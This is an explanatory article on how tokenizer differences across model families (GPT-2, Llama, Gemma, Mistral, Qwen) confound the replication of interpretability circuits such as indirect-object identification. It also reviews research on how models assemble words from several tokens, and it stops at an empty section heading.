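# Tokenizer differences as a confound when replicating language model circuits across model families

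## Circuits, tokens and why the tokenizer can mislead a replication

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what a trained neural network does by analyzing its internal computation. In language models, they often look for circuits, which are small sets of model components and connections that each carry out one task, such as identifying which of two people in a sentence received a gift. They found several of the best-known circuits in OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and have since looked for them in other model families. A model family, such as Llama, Gemma, Mistral or Qwen, is a line of models from one developer that share a design and usually a tokenizer.

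A tokenizer is the fixed procedure that cuts text into tokens before it reaches the model. Tokens are the units of a model's input and output, and each can be a word, part of a word, a group of digits or a symbol. Tokenizers differ between model families, so the same sentence can become fourteen tokens in one model and sixteen in another. Someone who repeats a GPT-2 experiment on a Llama model therefore changes the input as well as the model, often without meaning to. If the results differ, finding out which change was responsible takes extra work.

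### How a tokenizer cuts text

GPT-2's tokenizer and many later ones use byte-pair encoding, a compression method that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted to splitting words into subword units. Their procedure learns a vocabulary from a training text, starting with single characters and an end-of-word marker. It joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol and repeats this as many times as the designer chooses. The final vocabulary is the starting set plus one new symbol per merge. Frequent words end up as single symbols, and rare words remain split into several.

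Their toy example has four training words: low, lowest, newer and wider. With the end-of-word marker written as ·, the first four merges are:

1. r and · become r·
2. l and o become lo
3. lo and w become low
4. e and r· become er·

The tokenizer splits a new word into characters, then applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "lower", which isn't in the training text, starts as l, o, w, e, r, · and ends as two tokens, low and er·. If "lower" had been common in the training text, a later merge would probably have joined the two tokens. Several pairs in the example are equally frequent (w and e, for instance, also appear side by side in two of the words), so the order of merges depends on small details of the text and the program.

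Names are especially likely to be split differently by different tokenizers. Sennrich and colleagues, working on machine translation, noted that two encodings learned separately, one per language, may split the same name differently, which makes it harder for a network to match the pieces. They therefore learned one encoding from both languages together. Model families with separately built tokenizers have no such shared encoding.

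*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, which introduced GPT-2, describes a version of byte pair encoding that starts from the 256 possible bytes, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It blocks merges between different kinds of character, because otherwise the vocabulary filled up with variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". Spaces are an exception, so GPT-2's token for a name in mid-sentence includes the space before it. Removing that space or changing a capital letter can change how the name is split into tokens, and other model families have their own rules for spaces and digits.

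### Positions, heads and patching

All of these models are transformers, which keep one running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. In GPT-2, this vector starts as the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, and every layer reads it and adds its output to it. GPT-2 small, the smallest of the four GPT-2 models, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and its residual stream vectors have 768 entries.

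An attention head moves information between positions. At the position where it writes, the head forms a query and compares it with a key from that position and from each earlier one. These comparisons produce weights that sum to one, which the head uses to take a weighted sum of the values from those positions. A head "attends to" a token when the weight on that token's position is large. The rest of each layer, the MLP, works on each position separately.

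At the last position, the model turns the final vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The tokenizer therefore determines which answers the model can give in one step, as well as how many positions a sentence has.

For a task with one right answer and one tempting wrong one, the usual measure is the logit difference (LD):

LD = logit(right token) − logit(wrong token)

The logit difference (LD) equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities. An LD of 3.5 means that the model gives the right token about 33 times the probability of the wrong one. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for an interpretability software library, explains that the measure suits this work because it cancels parts of the task that are of no interest, such as whether the sentence calls for a name at all or for a word like "the" or "them".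 The tutorial also runs each prompt twice with the names' roles exchanged, so that a general preference for one name cancels too. In GPT-2 small, for example, a bias term near the output raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary" in any sentence.

Activation patching measures how much an internal component contributes to such a score by replacing its activation in one run with its activation from another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains this with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The experimenter stores one component's activation from that run, then substitutes it for the same component's activation while the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling where a landmark is. Token positions may not match between these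 sentences, because one landmark's name has two words and the other has one. Anyone patching a single position must therefore decide which position in the second sentence corresponds to "Eiffel".

Researchers usually avoid that decision by writing a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt that differ in a single token. They run the corrupted prompt, patch in one activation from the clean run, and rescale the outcome:

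patching score = (patched LD − corrupted LD) / (clean LD − corrupted LD)

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour, and a negative score means it moved the model further from that behaviour. The method has weaknesses unrelated to tokens. Makelov and colleagues show, for instance, that patching only a chosen direction within an activation can switch on a pathway the model does not normally use.

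### The indirect-object task in GPT-2 small

Indirect object identification (IOI) is a much-used test case. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". Mary is the indirect object (IO) and John is the subject (S). They generated the sentences from 15 templates, such as "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]", each of which also had a version with the first two names swapped. They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, and the mean difference between the two logits was 3.56.

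GPT-2's tokenizer splits the example sentence into 14 tokens. The circuit depends on five positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes them as single-token roles that all the templates share.

| Role | Token in the example | What happens at this position |
|---|---|---|
| IO | "Mary" (2nd) | Name-mover heads read the answer from here |
| S1 | first "John" (4th) | Duplicate-token heads attend back to here |
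| S1+1 | "went" (5th) | Previous-token heads copy information about S1 to here |
| S2 | second "John" (10th) | Duplicate-token and induction heads write that the name is a repeat |
| END | "to" (14th) | S-inhibition and name-mover heads write here |

In outline, the circuit finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. At S2, duplicate-token heads attend to S1, the earlier copy of the same token, and write a signal about the repeat. Induction heads at S2 write much the same signal by a second route, in which previous-token heads copy information about S1 to S1+1 and the induction heads use that copy to find S1+1. At END, four S-inhibition heads attend to S2 with an average weight of 0.51 and pass the signal into the queries of the name-mover heads in later layers, which makes those heads attend less to "John". The name movers then attend to IO with an average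 weight of 0.59 and copy the name there to the output.

The signal from the S-inhibition heads has two parts, one for the identity of the repeated token and one for its position. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching these heads from sentences in which they had reversed or scrambled one part or both. The resulting logit difference comes to roughly

LD ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

where P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and T is 1 for the original token signal, −1 for a reversed one and 0 for an unrelated name. Position thus counts for more than twice as much as identity. Wang and colleagues expect that the position signal is mostly relative, a pointer from S2 back to S1, because a longer opening to the sentence left the logit difference where it was (3.56 before, 3.57 after). If they are right, the pointer works in units of tokens, and a tokenizer that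 cuts the words between the two Johns differently will change the distance.

The whole circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Some lower the logit of the right answer, and others are backups that take over when the name movers are disabled. With every other head replaced by its average activation, the circuit keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the worst case, they found groups of heads whose removal left the circuit and the full model as much as 3.09 apart in logit difference. The circuit therefore only approximates the model it came from, and a replication in another family is being compared with that approximation.

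### Where the single-token assumption enters

Every name, place and object in the IOI templates is one token long in GPT-2. The templates satisfy the single-token assumption, which requires each slot filler and the answer to be exactly one token.

The description of the circuit depends on each name being a single token. S2 is one position only because "John" is one token. If a tokenizer split the name in two, S2 would cover two positions, and the token after the start of S1 would be the second half of the name instead of "went". The averaging step depends on this too. To disable a head at one position, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with a mean over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names in the slots. That mean is useful only if each position plays the same role in every sentence, and they give this alignment as their reason for choosing one-token words.

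A one-token answer also makes scoring simple, since the experimenter can subtract one logit at END from another. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of GPT-2 small, lists this among its reasons for choosing IOI. If a name is split into several tokens, the logits at END score only the first one. When both names begin with the same token, the logit difference is zero regardless of what the model has computed.

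Patching also requires the two prompts to line up token by token, because it copies an activation from one position in the clean run to the same position in the corrupted run. Replacing one name with another keeps the prompts aligned only if both names have the same number of tokens. The TransformerLens tutorial calls tokens "a massive headache" and warns that prompts of unequal length will break its code, because the final position moves. One of the fixes it offers is to pad the shorter prompts on the left so that the last token, END, is at the same position in every prompt. IO and S1 can still fall at different positions across prompts if the names differ in length.

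### One change of model, several changes at once

A confound is a second difference between two models that could explain a result credited to the first. Moving from GPT-2 small to Llama-3-8B changes the tokenizer, but also the architecture, the training data and the size, from 117 million parameters to about 8 billion. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) already includes IOI circuits for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If a study of this kind found no S-inhibition heads, or found them in an unexpected place, the tokenizer could have produced that result in three ways.

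The simplest way a tokenizer can mislead a replication is by making the model fail at the task, because the prompt template is split into tokens in a way that was rare in training. Haklay and colleagues report an extreme case from the greater-than task, which asks for a later year than the one in the prompt. GPT-2 small was right on 100% of prompts and Llama-3-8B on none, which they attribute to how Llama-3 splits four-digit years. A search for the circuit in Llama-3-8B would have found nothing, but that would not show that the model cannot compare numbers. Checking accuracy on the clean prompts catches this problem early.

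The IOI results in the same study are less clear-cut. GPT-2 small scored 92.5% and 87.1% on the two name orders, against 71.7% and 73.4% for Llama-3-8B. Haklay and colleagues do not attribute this gap to the tokenizer, and the accuracies alone are not enough to identify the cause. They then searched for each model's circuit using only the prompts that model answered correctly. This is reasonable, but the two circuits may come from different sets of sentences. Comparing accuracies across studies is even riskier. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports 79.7% for GPT-2 small on IOI, far below the 99.3% reported by Wang and colleagues, who required only that the indirect object outscore the subject.

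In the second case the model performs the task, perhaps by the same mechanism as GPT-2, but the measurement is misaligned. If a tokenizer splits "John" into "Jo" and "hn", every later token shifts, so a patch aimed at the tenth position now hits the comma instead of the second "John". Averages over sentences mix tokens with different roles, and the score at END covers only half a name. The effects of individual heads then look weak or scattered, and the experimenter may conclude that the circuit is missing. The experimenter can correct this in the analysis by finding each role's tokens under the new tokenizer and comparing those.

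The third case is harder to detect because the measurement can be sound and the difference real. When a tokenizer splits a name, the model has to combine the pieces into one representation, which researchers call detokenization. It also has to recognize a repeated sequence, where GPT-2 small only had to match one token, and it may need several steps to output the answer. Extra heads could well take part in all this. The circuit would then be different, but it would be premature to conclude that Llama solves the task differently from GPT-2, since GPT-2 might use similar extra heads on names that its own tokenizer splits. Running GPT-2 on such names would test this.

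There is some reason to expect circuits to be this sensitive to their input. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* shows that a circuit found on one version of the IOI prompt can score noticeably lower on a version with a different name order or a third person in the sentence, even with the same model and tokenizer. Splitting the same prompt into different tokens might therefore lower the score too.

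But the tokenizer is only one possible cause of differences between circuits. Wang and colleagues also did a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 medium, which has the same tokenizer and training text as GPT-2 small but about three times as many parameters. As in the small model, only a few heads acted directly on the output, but not all of them attended to the two names. The tokenizer cannot explain that difference, and Llama models differ from GPT-2 small in size much more than GPT-2 medium does.

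## How each model family splits names, numbers and spaces

Four tokenizer properties determine whether a prompt written for GPT-2 keeps its token positions in another model family: vocabulary size, the rule for splitting digits, the treatment of spaces, and whether the software adds a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before the text. The last column of the table gives the usual BOS default in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which is commonly used to load these models. Users can override this default.

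| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Digits | Spaces | BOS added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | Merged by frequency | Joined to the next word or number | No |
| Pythia (GPT-NeoX) | 50,257 | Merged by frequency | As GPT-2, plus tokens for runs of spaces | No |
| Llama 1 and 2 | 32,000 | One at a time | Joined to the next word; one added at the start of a string | Yes |
| Llama 3 | 128,256 | Groups of up to three, from the left | Joined to the next word, separate before a number | Yes |
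| Mistral 7B (v0.3) | 32,768 | One at a time | As Llama 2 | Yes |
| Gemma 2 | about 256,000 | One at a time | Joined to the next word, separate before a number | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 | about 152,000 | One at a time | Joined to the next word, separate before a number | No |

Models in the same family can have different tokenizers. Meta used essentially the same tokenizer for Llama 1 and Llama 2, but introduced a new one with Llama 3, according to *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026). Comparing Llama 2 with Llama 3 therefore has the same confound as comparing two families. Gemma 3's vocabulary has 262,000 tokens according to *Tokka-Bench* (2026), slightly more than Gemma 2's. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 32,768 tokens for Mistral Large 2, the same number as for the smaller Mistral model in the table, but Mistral AI also has a quite different tokenizer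 called Tekken.

Models from different developers can also share a tokenizer. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Pythia models reuse the tokenizer of GPT-NeoX-20B, an earlier model from the research group EleutherAI, and that Meta's OPT models reuse GPT-2's. Replicating a GPT-2 circuit in OPT would therefore leave the tokenizer unchanged.

### Digits

Llama 1 and 2, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 split numbers into single digits, but Llama 3 groups digits. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, lists the tokens for a range of small numbers. For example, 10 is two tokens, 1 and 0, in Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, but a single token in Llama 3. *Benford's Curse* (2025) divides the models the same way and places Llama 3.1 in the multi-digit group.

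The difference comes from pre-tokenization, a step before byte-pair encoding in which most tokenizers cut the text into coarse pieces with a fixed pattern. Merges then happen only within each piece, so a learned token can never cross a cut, as *TokEval* (2026) explains. A pattern that isolates every digit therefore rules out a token for "17", however often "17" occurs in the training text. Llama 3's pattern, shown in PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.modules.tokenizers._tiktoken*, allows runs of one to three digits.

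Such a pattern sets only an upper limit on the length of digit tokens. *TokEval* includes tokenizers whose pattern allowed longer digit tokens but whose vocabularies contain only the ten single-digit ones. *Can LLMs predict the convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent?* (Zekri, Benechehab and Redko, 2024) reports that Llama 3, by contrast, has a separate token for every three-digit number.

Llama 3 groups digits from the left. *IGC* (2025), a study that adds a calculator to Llama 3.1 8B, found that the tokenizer consistently takes three digits at a time and leaves any remaining one or two for the end. It splits 1732 into 173 and 2, and 17320 into 173 and 20. The token 173 stands for 173 tens in the first number and 173 hundreds in the second, so its place value depends on digits the model has not yet processed. Grouping from the right, which *TokEval* describes as another option, would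 split 1732 into 1 and 732, so the groups would align with thousands and units.

GPT-2 has no special rule for the length of a digit group, so its digit merges depend on frequency alone, with irregular results. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, mapped which three-digit strings have their own token in GPT-3's tokenizer. They found that nearly all multiples of ten do, but saw no other clear structure. For example, 710 may have a token while 711 does not. Four-digit numbers also split in several different ways. The map is a good guide to GPT-2 as well, because its tokenizer gave the same output as GPT-3's in every case analysed in *Towards Linguistically-Aware and Language-Independent Tokenization for Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024).

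In mid-sentence, GPT-2's tokenizer encodes a recent year such as 2016 as one token but 1732 as two. Researchers who want every year in a template to split the same way have to filter the years by their tokens. They have to repeat the filtering for Pythia, because its tokenizer learned its digit merges from different text.

The newest releases also split numbers differently. *LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026), a study of Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, describes Qwen's tokenizer as still processing digits individually. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have a separate token for every one-, two- and three-digit number. Llama 3 does too.

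### Spaces, and the token at the start of a string

Like GPT-2's tokenizer, the other six join a mid-sentence word to the space before it. The tokenizers differ in how they handle the first word of a string, which has no space before it.

GPT-2's tokenizer doesn't add a space before the first word, so "John" at the start of a prompt and "John" later in the prompt are different tokens. If an IOI template opened with the repeated name, GPT-2's duplicate-token heads would have no exact match to detect. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes this as an inconsistency and reports that its own tokenizer treats the first word like any other. Common software makes this behavior optional and may have it switched off, so it is worth checking the first token when working with Pythia, which uses the same tokenizer.

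The Llama 1, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B tokenizers use the conventions of SentencePiece, a library for building tokenizers. *Training and Evaluation of a Multilingual Tokenizer for GPT-SW3* (2023) explains how SentencePiece handles spaces. The library replaces each space with the character ▁, which normally becomes part of the next word's first token. With a setting called the dummy prefix, it also adds ▁ at the start of the string, so "John" alone gives the same token, ▁John, as "John" in mid-sentence.

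If the string is a number and the tokenizer isolates digits, the added mark can't merge with the first digit and becomes a separate token. Cacioli's table shows this for Mistral 7B, which uses two tokens for 9 and four for 100. Gemma 2 uses one and three. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) reports that Google also trained the Gemma tokenizers with SentencePiece, so a researcher can't tell from the library's name whether a tokenizer adds a mark.

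This convention breaks the usual GPT-2 test for single-token names, which is to put a space before the name, tokenize the result and keep the name if there is exactly one token. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) built a word list this way. It started from the 123,455 entries of a pronouncing dictionary, kept only one-syllable words, and required each word and its leading space to form a single token under two OpenAI tokenizers and Qwen2.5's. The list now has 2,220 words. The test was valid there because none of the three tokenizers adds a mark of its own.

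With Llama 2, every name fails the same test because the tokenizer adds a space to a string that already starts with one, so " John" becomes ▁ followed by ▁John. Leaving out the space fixes the test for Llama 2 but breaks it for GPT-2, where the test then covers the token for a name at the start of a string instead of the one in the sentence. If the software also adds a BOS token, the count rises by one more, with or without the space. Counting the tokens that the name occupies inside a complete prompt avoids all of these errors.

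A related mistake affects the score without producing an error message. Computing a logit difference requires the IDs of the two answer tokens, and a short program might get them by tokenizing each name and taking the first ID. If the tokenizer adds a BOS token at the start, that ID is the same for "Mary" and "John", and the logit difference is exactly zero on every prompt. Skipping the BOS token does not help if the program passed " Mary" and " John" to Llama 2, because the next token is the bare space mark for both names.

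Whether a prompt starts with a BOS token depends on the software as well as the model. In the PyTorch code for Llama 3, the caller specifies each time whether to add one. TransformerLens adds one by default, even for GPT-2, so two studies of the same GPT-2 sentence can number its positions differently. The shift is the same for every prompt and easy to correct once the experimenter knows about it.

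In the middle of a sentence, Llama 3 makes the space before a number a separate token, because its pattern lets a space join the letters after it but not digits. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 also split off the space. Mistral 7B's extra token in Cacioli's table therefore sets it apart only when numbers are tokenized alone, not when they follow a word in a sentence. GPT-2 is the exception, since it can merge the space into the first digits.

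### Why larger vocabularies do not keep the same words whole

A larger vocabulary generally has room for more whole words. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) counted tokens that begin a word and consist of at least five letters, all lowercase. These made up roughly 15% of each vocabulary it examined, or about 4,800 tokens in the smallest (32,000 tokens) and 38,000 in the largest (256,000 tokens). Some of them are fragments such as "libert", and the count leaves out names because they start with a capital.

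A larger vocabulary can split a word that a smaller one keeps whole, because the model families' tokenizers learned from different texts, in which different strings are frequent. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of "teh", a typing error that is more likely to get its own token from unedited web pages than from carefully edited text. Whether a name gets its own token also depends on the text, since names are more or less common in different countries and kinds of writing. If two byte-pair tokenizers learned from the same text under the same rules, the larger one would continue the smaller one's list of merges and keep whole every word that the smaller one did.

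GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX have equally large vocabularies, according to Black and colleagues, but the tokens in them differ. Black and colleagues trained the GPT-NeoX tokenizer on the Pile, a collection that includes academic papers, program code and film subtitles. The tokenizer also uses part of its vocabulary for runs of up to 24 spaces, which are useful in code but irrelevant to names.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Llama 3's vocabulary as 100,000 tokens from an existing OpenAI tokenizer plus 28,000 for other languages. English text averages 3.94 characters per token, up from 3.17 in Llama 2, but Meta found that the 28,000 extra tokens did not change how English is split. *Tokka-Bench* similarly found that Gemma 3 averages 4.30 bytes per token over many languages, close to the 4.25 of gpt-oss, even though Gemma 3 has some 60,000 more tokens.

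Comparisons of vocabularies suggest that shared ancestry predicts overlap better than size does. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) counted how many of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens occur in other vocabularies. Mistral's contains 24,184 of them, while Llama 3's contains only 9,651 despite being four times as large. These counts probably understate the overlap, because the tokenizers mark a leading space with different symbols and none of the shared tokens listed in the paper has such a symbol. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) removed these symbols before comparing vocabularies and still found separate clusters. Mistral's vocabulary is in a group with GPT-2's, while Llama 3 and OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, both have vocabularies built on that of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

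A replication can use a separate name list for each tokenizer or one list for all families. *Instruction Capacity* recommends building a new word list for each tokenizer and relies on averaging over random words to keep the measurements comparable. That is reasonable for measuring behaviour, but in a circuit comparison it adds another difference between the runs, because the names vary by family. Using only names that are single tokens in every family removes that difference, but it favours very common names, and the circuit may not work the same way on others.

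### One sentence and one year, token by token

The following table shows how five tokenizers split the IOI sentence about Mary and John. Slashes separate tokens, ▁ stands for a space in all five, and (BOS) marks the extra token that the default settings add.

| Tokenizer | Tokens | Count |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | When / ▁Mary / ▁and / ▁John / ▁went / ▁to / ▁the / ▁store / , / ▁John / ▁gave / ▁a / ▁drink / ▁to | 14 |
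| Llama 2 | (BOS) / ▁When / ▁Mary / ▁and / ▁John / ▁went / ▁to / ▁the / ▁store / , / ▁John / ▁gave / ▁a / ▁drink / ▁to | 15 |
| Llama 3 | (BOS) / When / ▁Mary / ▁and / ▁John / ▁went / ▁to / ▁the / ▁store / , / ▁John / ▁gave / ▁a / ▁drink / ▁to | 15 |
| Gemma 2 | (BOS) / When / ▁Mary / ▁and / ▁John / ▁went / ▁to / ▁the / ▁store / , / ▁John / ▁gave / ▁a / ▁drink / ▁to | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 | When / ▁Mary / ▁and / ▁John / ▁went / ▁to / ▁the / ▁store / , / ▁John / ▁gave / ▁a / ▁drink / ▁to | 14 |

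The words are so common that each is a single token even in Llama 2's small vocabulary. Apart from the BOS token and the mark on "When", the five sequences are the same. If a study used only this sentence and allowed for the BOS token, split names could not cause differences in its results. They could if the experimenter drew names from a longer list.

*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) shows how Llama 2 splits less common words. It splits "northeastern" into ▁n, ort, he and astern, none of which means north or east. It splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four. In a passage about the jazz pianist Thelonious Monk, it splits "Monk" into Mon and k.

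Llama 2 splits Monk into two tokens, so replacing both mentions of John with Monk lengthens the IOI sentence to 16 tokens, not counting the BOS token. The first mention covers positions 4 and 5, the second covers 11 and 12, and the final "to" moves from position 14 to 16. The number of names on the original IOI list that split like this varies by model family.

The year 1732 varies more than the sentence does. These are its tokens after the word "year":

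| Tokenizer | " 1732" in mid-sentence | Count |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ▁17 / 32 | 2 |
| Llama 2 | ▁ / 1 / 7 / 3 / 2 | 5 |
| Llama 3 | ▁ / 173 / 2 | 3 |
| Gemma 2 | ▁ / 1 / 7 / 3 / 2 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 | ▁ / 1 / 7 / 3 / 2 | 5 |

Only GPT-2 puts a token boundary between the century and the last two digits of a year without splitting either part. The one-digit tokenizers also put a boundary there, but they split each part into two tokens. Llama 3 has no boundary there because its first digit token combines the century with the decade. The greater-than template ends the prompt at "17" and leaves the model to complete a later year. It fails on Llama 3 because the tokenizer would not normally split a year at that point.

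## How models assemble a word from several tokens

When Llama 2's tokenizer splits the name Monk into Mon and k, the model starts with two vectors, neither of which represents the person. The early layers combine them in a process called detokenization, usually at the word's last token, because each position can take in information only from itself and earlier positions.

When a name is split into several tokens, a head that compares or copies names can't use the whole name until the model has assembled it. If one model needs two layers for this and another needs seven, the same circuit may sit at different depths in the two models. Comparing circuits on such names therefore requires knowing how this assembly, called detokenization, works and what determines how many layers it takes.

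### Early evidence from individual neurons

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "detokenization" to Elhage and colleagues, who used it in 2022 to explain what the early layers of their own models did. They had found neurons that responded to "Libertarian", for example, which the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian".

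In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for similar neurons in the Pythia models. They chose 21 compound terms, such as "social security", and found many neurons that responded to the two words together but not to either word in other contexts. On a wider range of text, however, each of these neurons also responded to many unrelated token sequences. For example, one neuron in the smallest Pythia model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

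Several neurons together can identify a term, though a single neuron can't. When Gurnee and colleagues summed the activations of three neurons, the total separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed. They suggest that early layers hold a "pseudo-vocabulary" of common sequences, with far more entries than neurons. Entries can share neurons effectively here because only one two-token sequence can end at any given token, so two entries are never correct at the same position. The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that the model needs these neurons to understand the term.

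Each layer in the Pythia models computes attention and the MLP in parallel from the same input, so the first MLP depends only on the current token. In GPT-2, the MLP runs after attention and can use information that attention has just moved from earlier tokens. MLP neurons that respond to multi-token words can therefore appear one layer earlier in GPT-2 than in Pythia, regardless of how the tokenizers differ.

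### Recovering the whole word from its last token

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for the assembled words themselves. Their main results are for Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B showed similar trends.

The first experiment tested whether the model represents words and nonwords differently. Kaplan and colleagues took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling tokens between them, keeping beginnings at the beginning and endings at the end. Using only the vector at the last token, a simple classifier, or probe, then labelled each item according to the four most similar items in its training set. Accuracy was close to chance in the first layers, rose between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% in layer 13.

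The tokens of a real word also occur together more often than shuffled tokens do, and the probe might have detected only that. If so, it should have done nearly as well at the second-to-last token of longer words, but it reached only 61% there. Its mistakes were plausible, such as rejecting the rare word "Unitarianism" and accepting the nonword "nonwith".

A model could tell words from nonwords without identifying the word, so Kaplan and colleagues tested identification separately. They took single-token words from Wikipedia text and split them at random into two to five tokens, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They ran the model on the pieces, with the preceding 100 tokens as context. At each layer, they checked whether the vector at the last piece was closer to the original word's input embedding than to that of any other token. This was true of more than 80% of the words at layer 15,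 and of 93.2% in at least one layer. When they introduced typing errors instead of splitting the words cleanly, the figure at the best layer was about 40%.

Words that the tokenizer always splits have no embedding of their own to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method in which the model itself decodes the vector. They gave it the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", with the vector from the word's last token in place of X, and counted how often it wrote the right word. It did so in 64% of cases with vectors from layers 5 to 7, although it had never received such vectors as input during training.

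For 22.6% of the words, the test failed at every layer. Kaplan and colleagues take this as a hint that the model's inner lexicon, their name for its store of known words, lacks these words. But the test can't distinguish a missing word from one that the model represents in a form it can't use when the vector enters at the bottom of the network.

A practical application gives some further support to the idea that these vectors work as words. Kaplan and colleagues converted them into new vocabulary entries, using learned linear maps and a short training run that left the rest of the model unchanged. On Wikipedia text, the expanded model predicted the next token correctly 51.9% of the time, against 52.2% for the original. Accuracy fell to 47.3% when they built the new entries by averaging the embeddings of the pieces, so the assembled vectors evidently contain information that the average lacks.

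In these results, the layer at which a model appears to assemble a word depends heavily on the measurement. In the same model, the vector looks most like an input embedding around layer 15 but works best in the repetition test at layers 5 to 7. A claim that a model "detokenizes at layer 7" is therefore comparable only with results from the same test.

### A proposed division of labour

Kaplan and colleagues propose that attention first gathers a word's pieces at its last token and that the MLPs then look up the word. In 5,571 two-token words, they measured attention from the second token to the first and compared it with attention from single-token words to the token before them. Attention within the split words was stronger in layers 1 and 2, counting from 0, and weaker from layer 3 to layer 17. The model seems to collect the first piece early and then mostly stop attending to it. This may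 be related to token erasure, the early-layer drop in how well a probe can read the current and preceding tokens from a word's last token.

To test the lookup step, they examined what each MLP adds to the residual stream. In 70% of cases in the typing-error experiment, the output of at least one MLP was closer to the embedding of the intended word than to any other, usually a few layers before the residual stream was.

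They then removed the MLP outputs that matched the word, about 5% of the total. For words such as "eating", which is split into "eat" and "ing", this reduced recovery from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random outputs had little or no effect. The test is partly circular because it removes the outputs that resemble the word and then measures whether the result resembles the word.

A second experiment avoids that problem by scoring the model's answers. When Kaplan and colleagues split a country's name into two tokens, the model still named the capital correctly 88% of the time, compared with 95% for the intact name. Accuracy on the split names fell to 74% when they removed random MLP outputs, and to 41% when they removed the outputs that carried the country's name. Some of the loss is therefore general damage, but most of it comes from losing the name.

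### First-layer attention in GPT-2 small

The models in that study are much larger than GPT-2 small. Kamoda and colleagues analysed GPT-2 small itself, using only its weights. This is possible in the first layer because the input there is just a token embedding plus a position embedding. Before the softmax, the score that a head at position i gives to an earlier position j is

score(i, j) = (e_i + p_i) W (e_j + p_j)ᵀ / (σ_i σ_j) + b (e_j + p_j)ᵀ / σ_j

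where e is a token embedding, p is a position embedding, W and b are fixed weights of the head, and σ is the scale factor from layer normalization. Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms, and each can be studied separately.

The term e_i W e_jᵀ depends only on the two tokens. Kamoda and colleagues fixed the current token, calculated this term for all 50,257 possible earlier tokens, and ranked the results. For the fragment "iens", the top token in head 7 was "sap" with a leading space, which completes "sapiens". The second was "Al", which completes "Aliens". They also checked how well each head's scores picked out token pairs that are frequent in web text. Head 7 did best, averaging 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

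The same head also links whole words. For "Jackson", its highest-scoring earlier tokens include Peter, Jesse and Michael. The head therefore seems to respond to tokens that often go together, whether or not they form a single word.

Head 1 instead gives its highest scores to a token identical to the current one. This helps little with assembling words, but a duplicate-token head in the indirect-object circuit has to do the same thing. If a tokenizer splits a name, a first-layer head of this kind can match the pieces but not the whole name, because the model hasn't assembled it yet.

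The two terms that depend only on position favour nearby tokens. One rises steadily towards the current position, and the other rises and falls in waves but is also high close by. After the softmax, their sum puts almost all the weight on the nearest positions. GPT-2 had to learn this preference during training because it gives every position its own vector and has no built-in measure of distance.

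Kamoda and colleagues acknowledge that they explain only part of the process. When a word is a single token, the model doesn't need to collect the token before it, and their analysis doesn't show how the model turns the mechanism off in that case. Others also can't simply repeat the full analysis on newer models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2, because these models lack the bias terms that b comes from and don't add position embeddings to their token embeddings.

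### Testing the two steps separately in Llama 2

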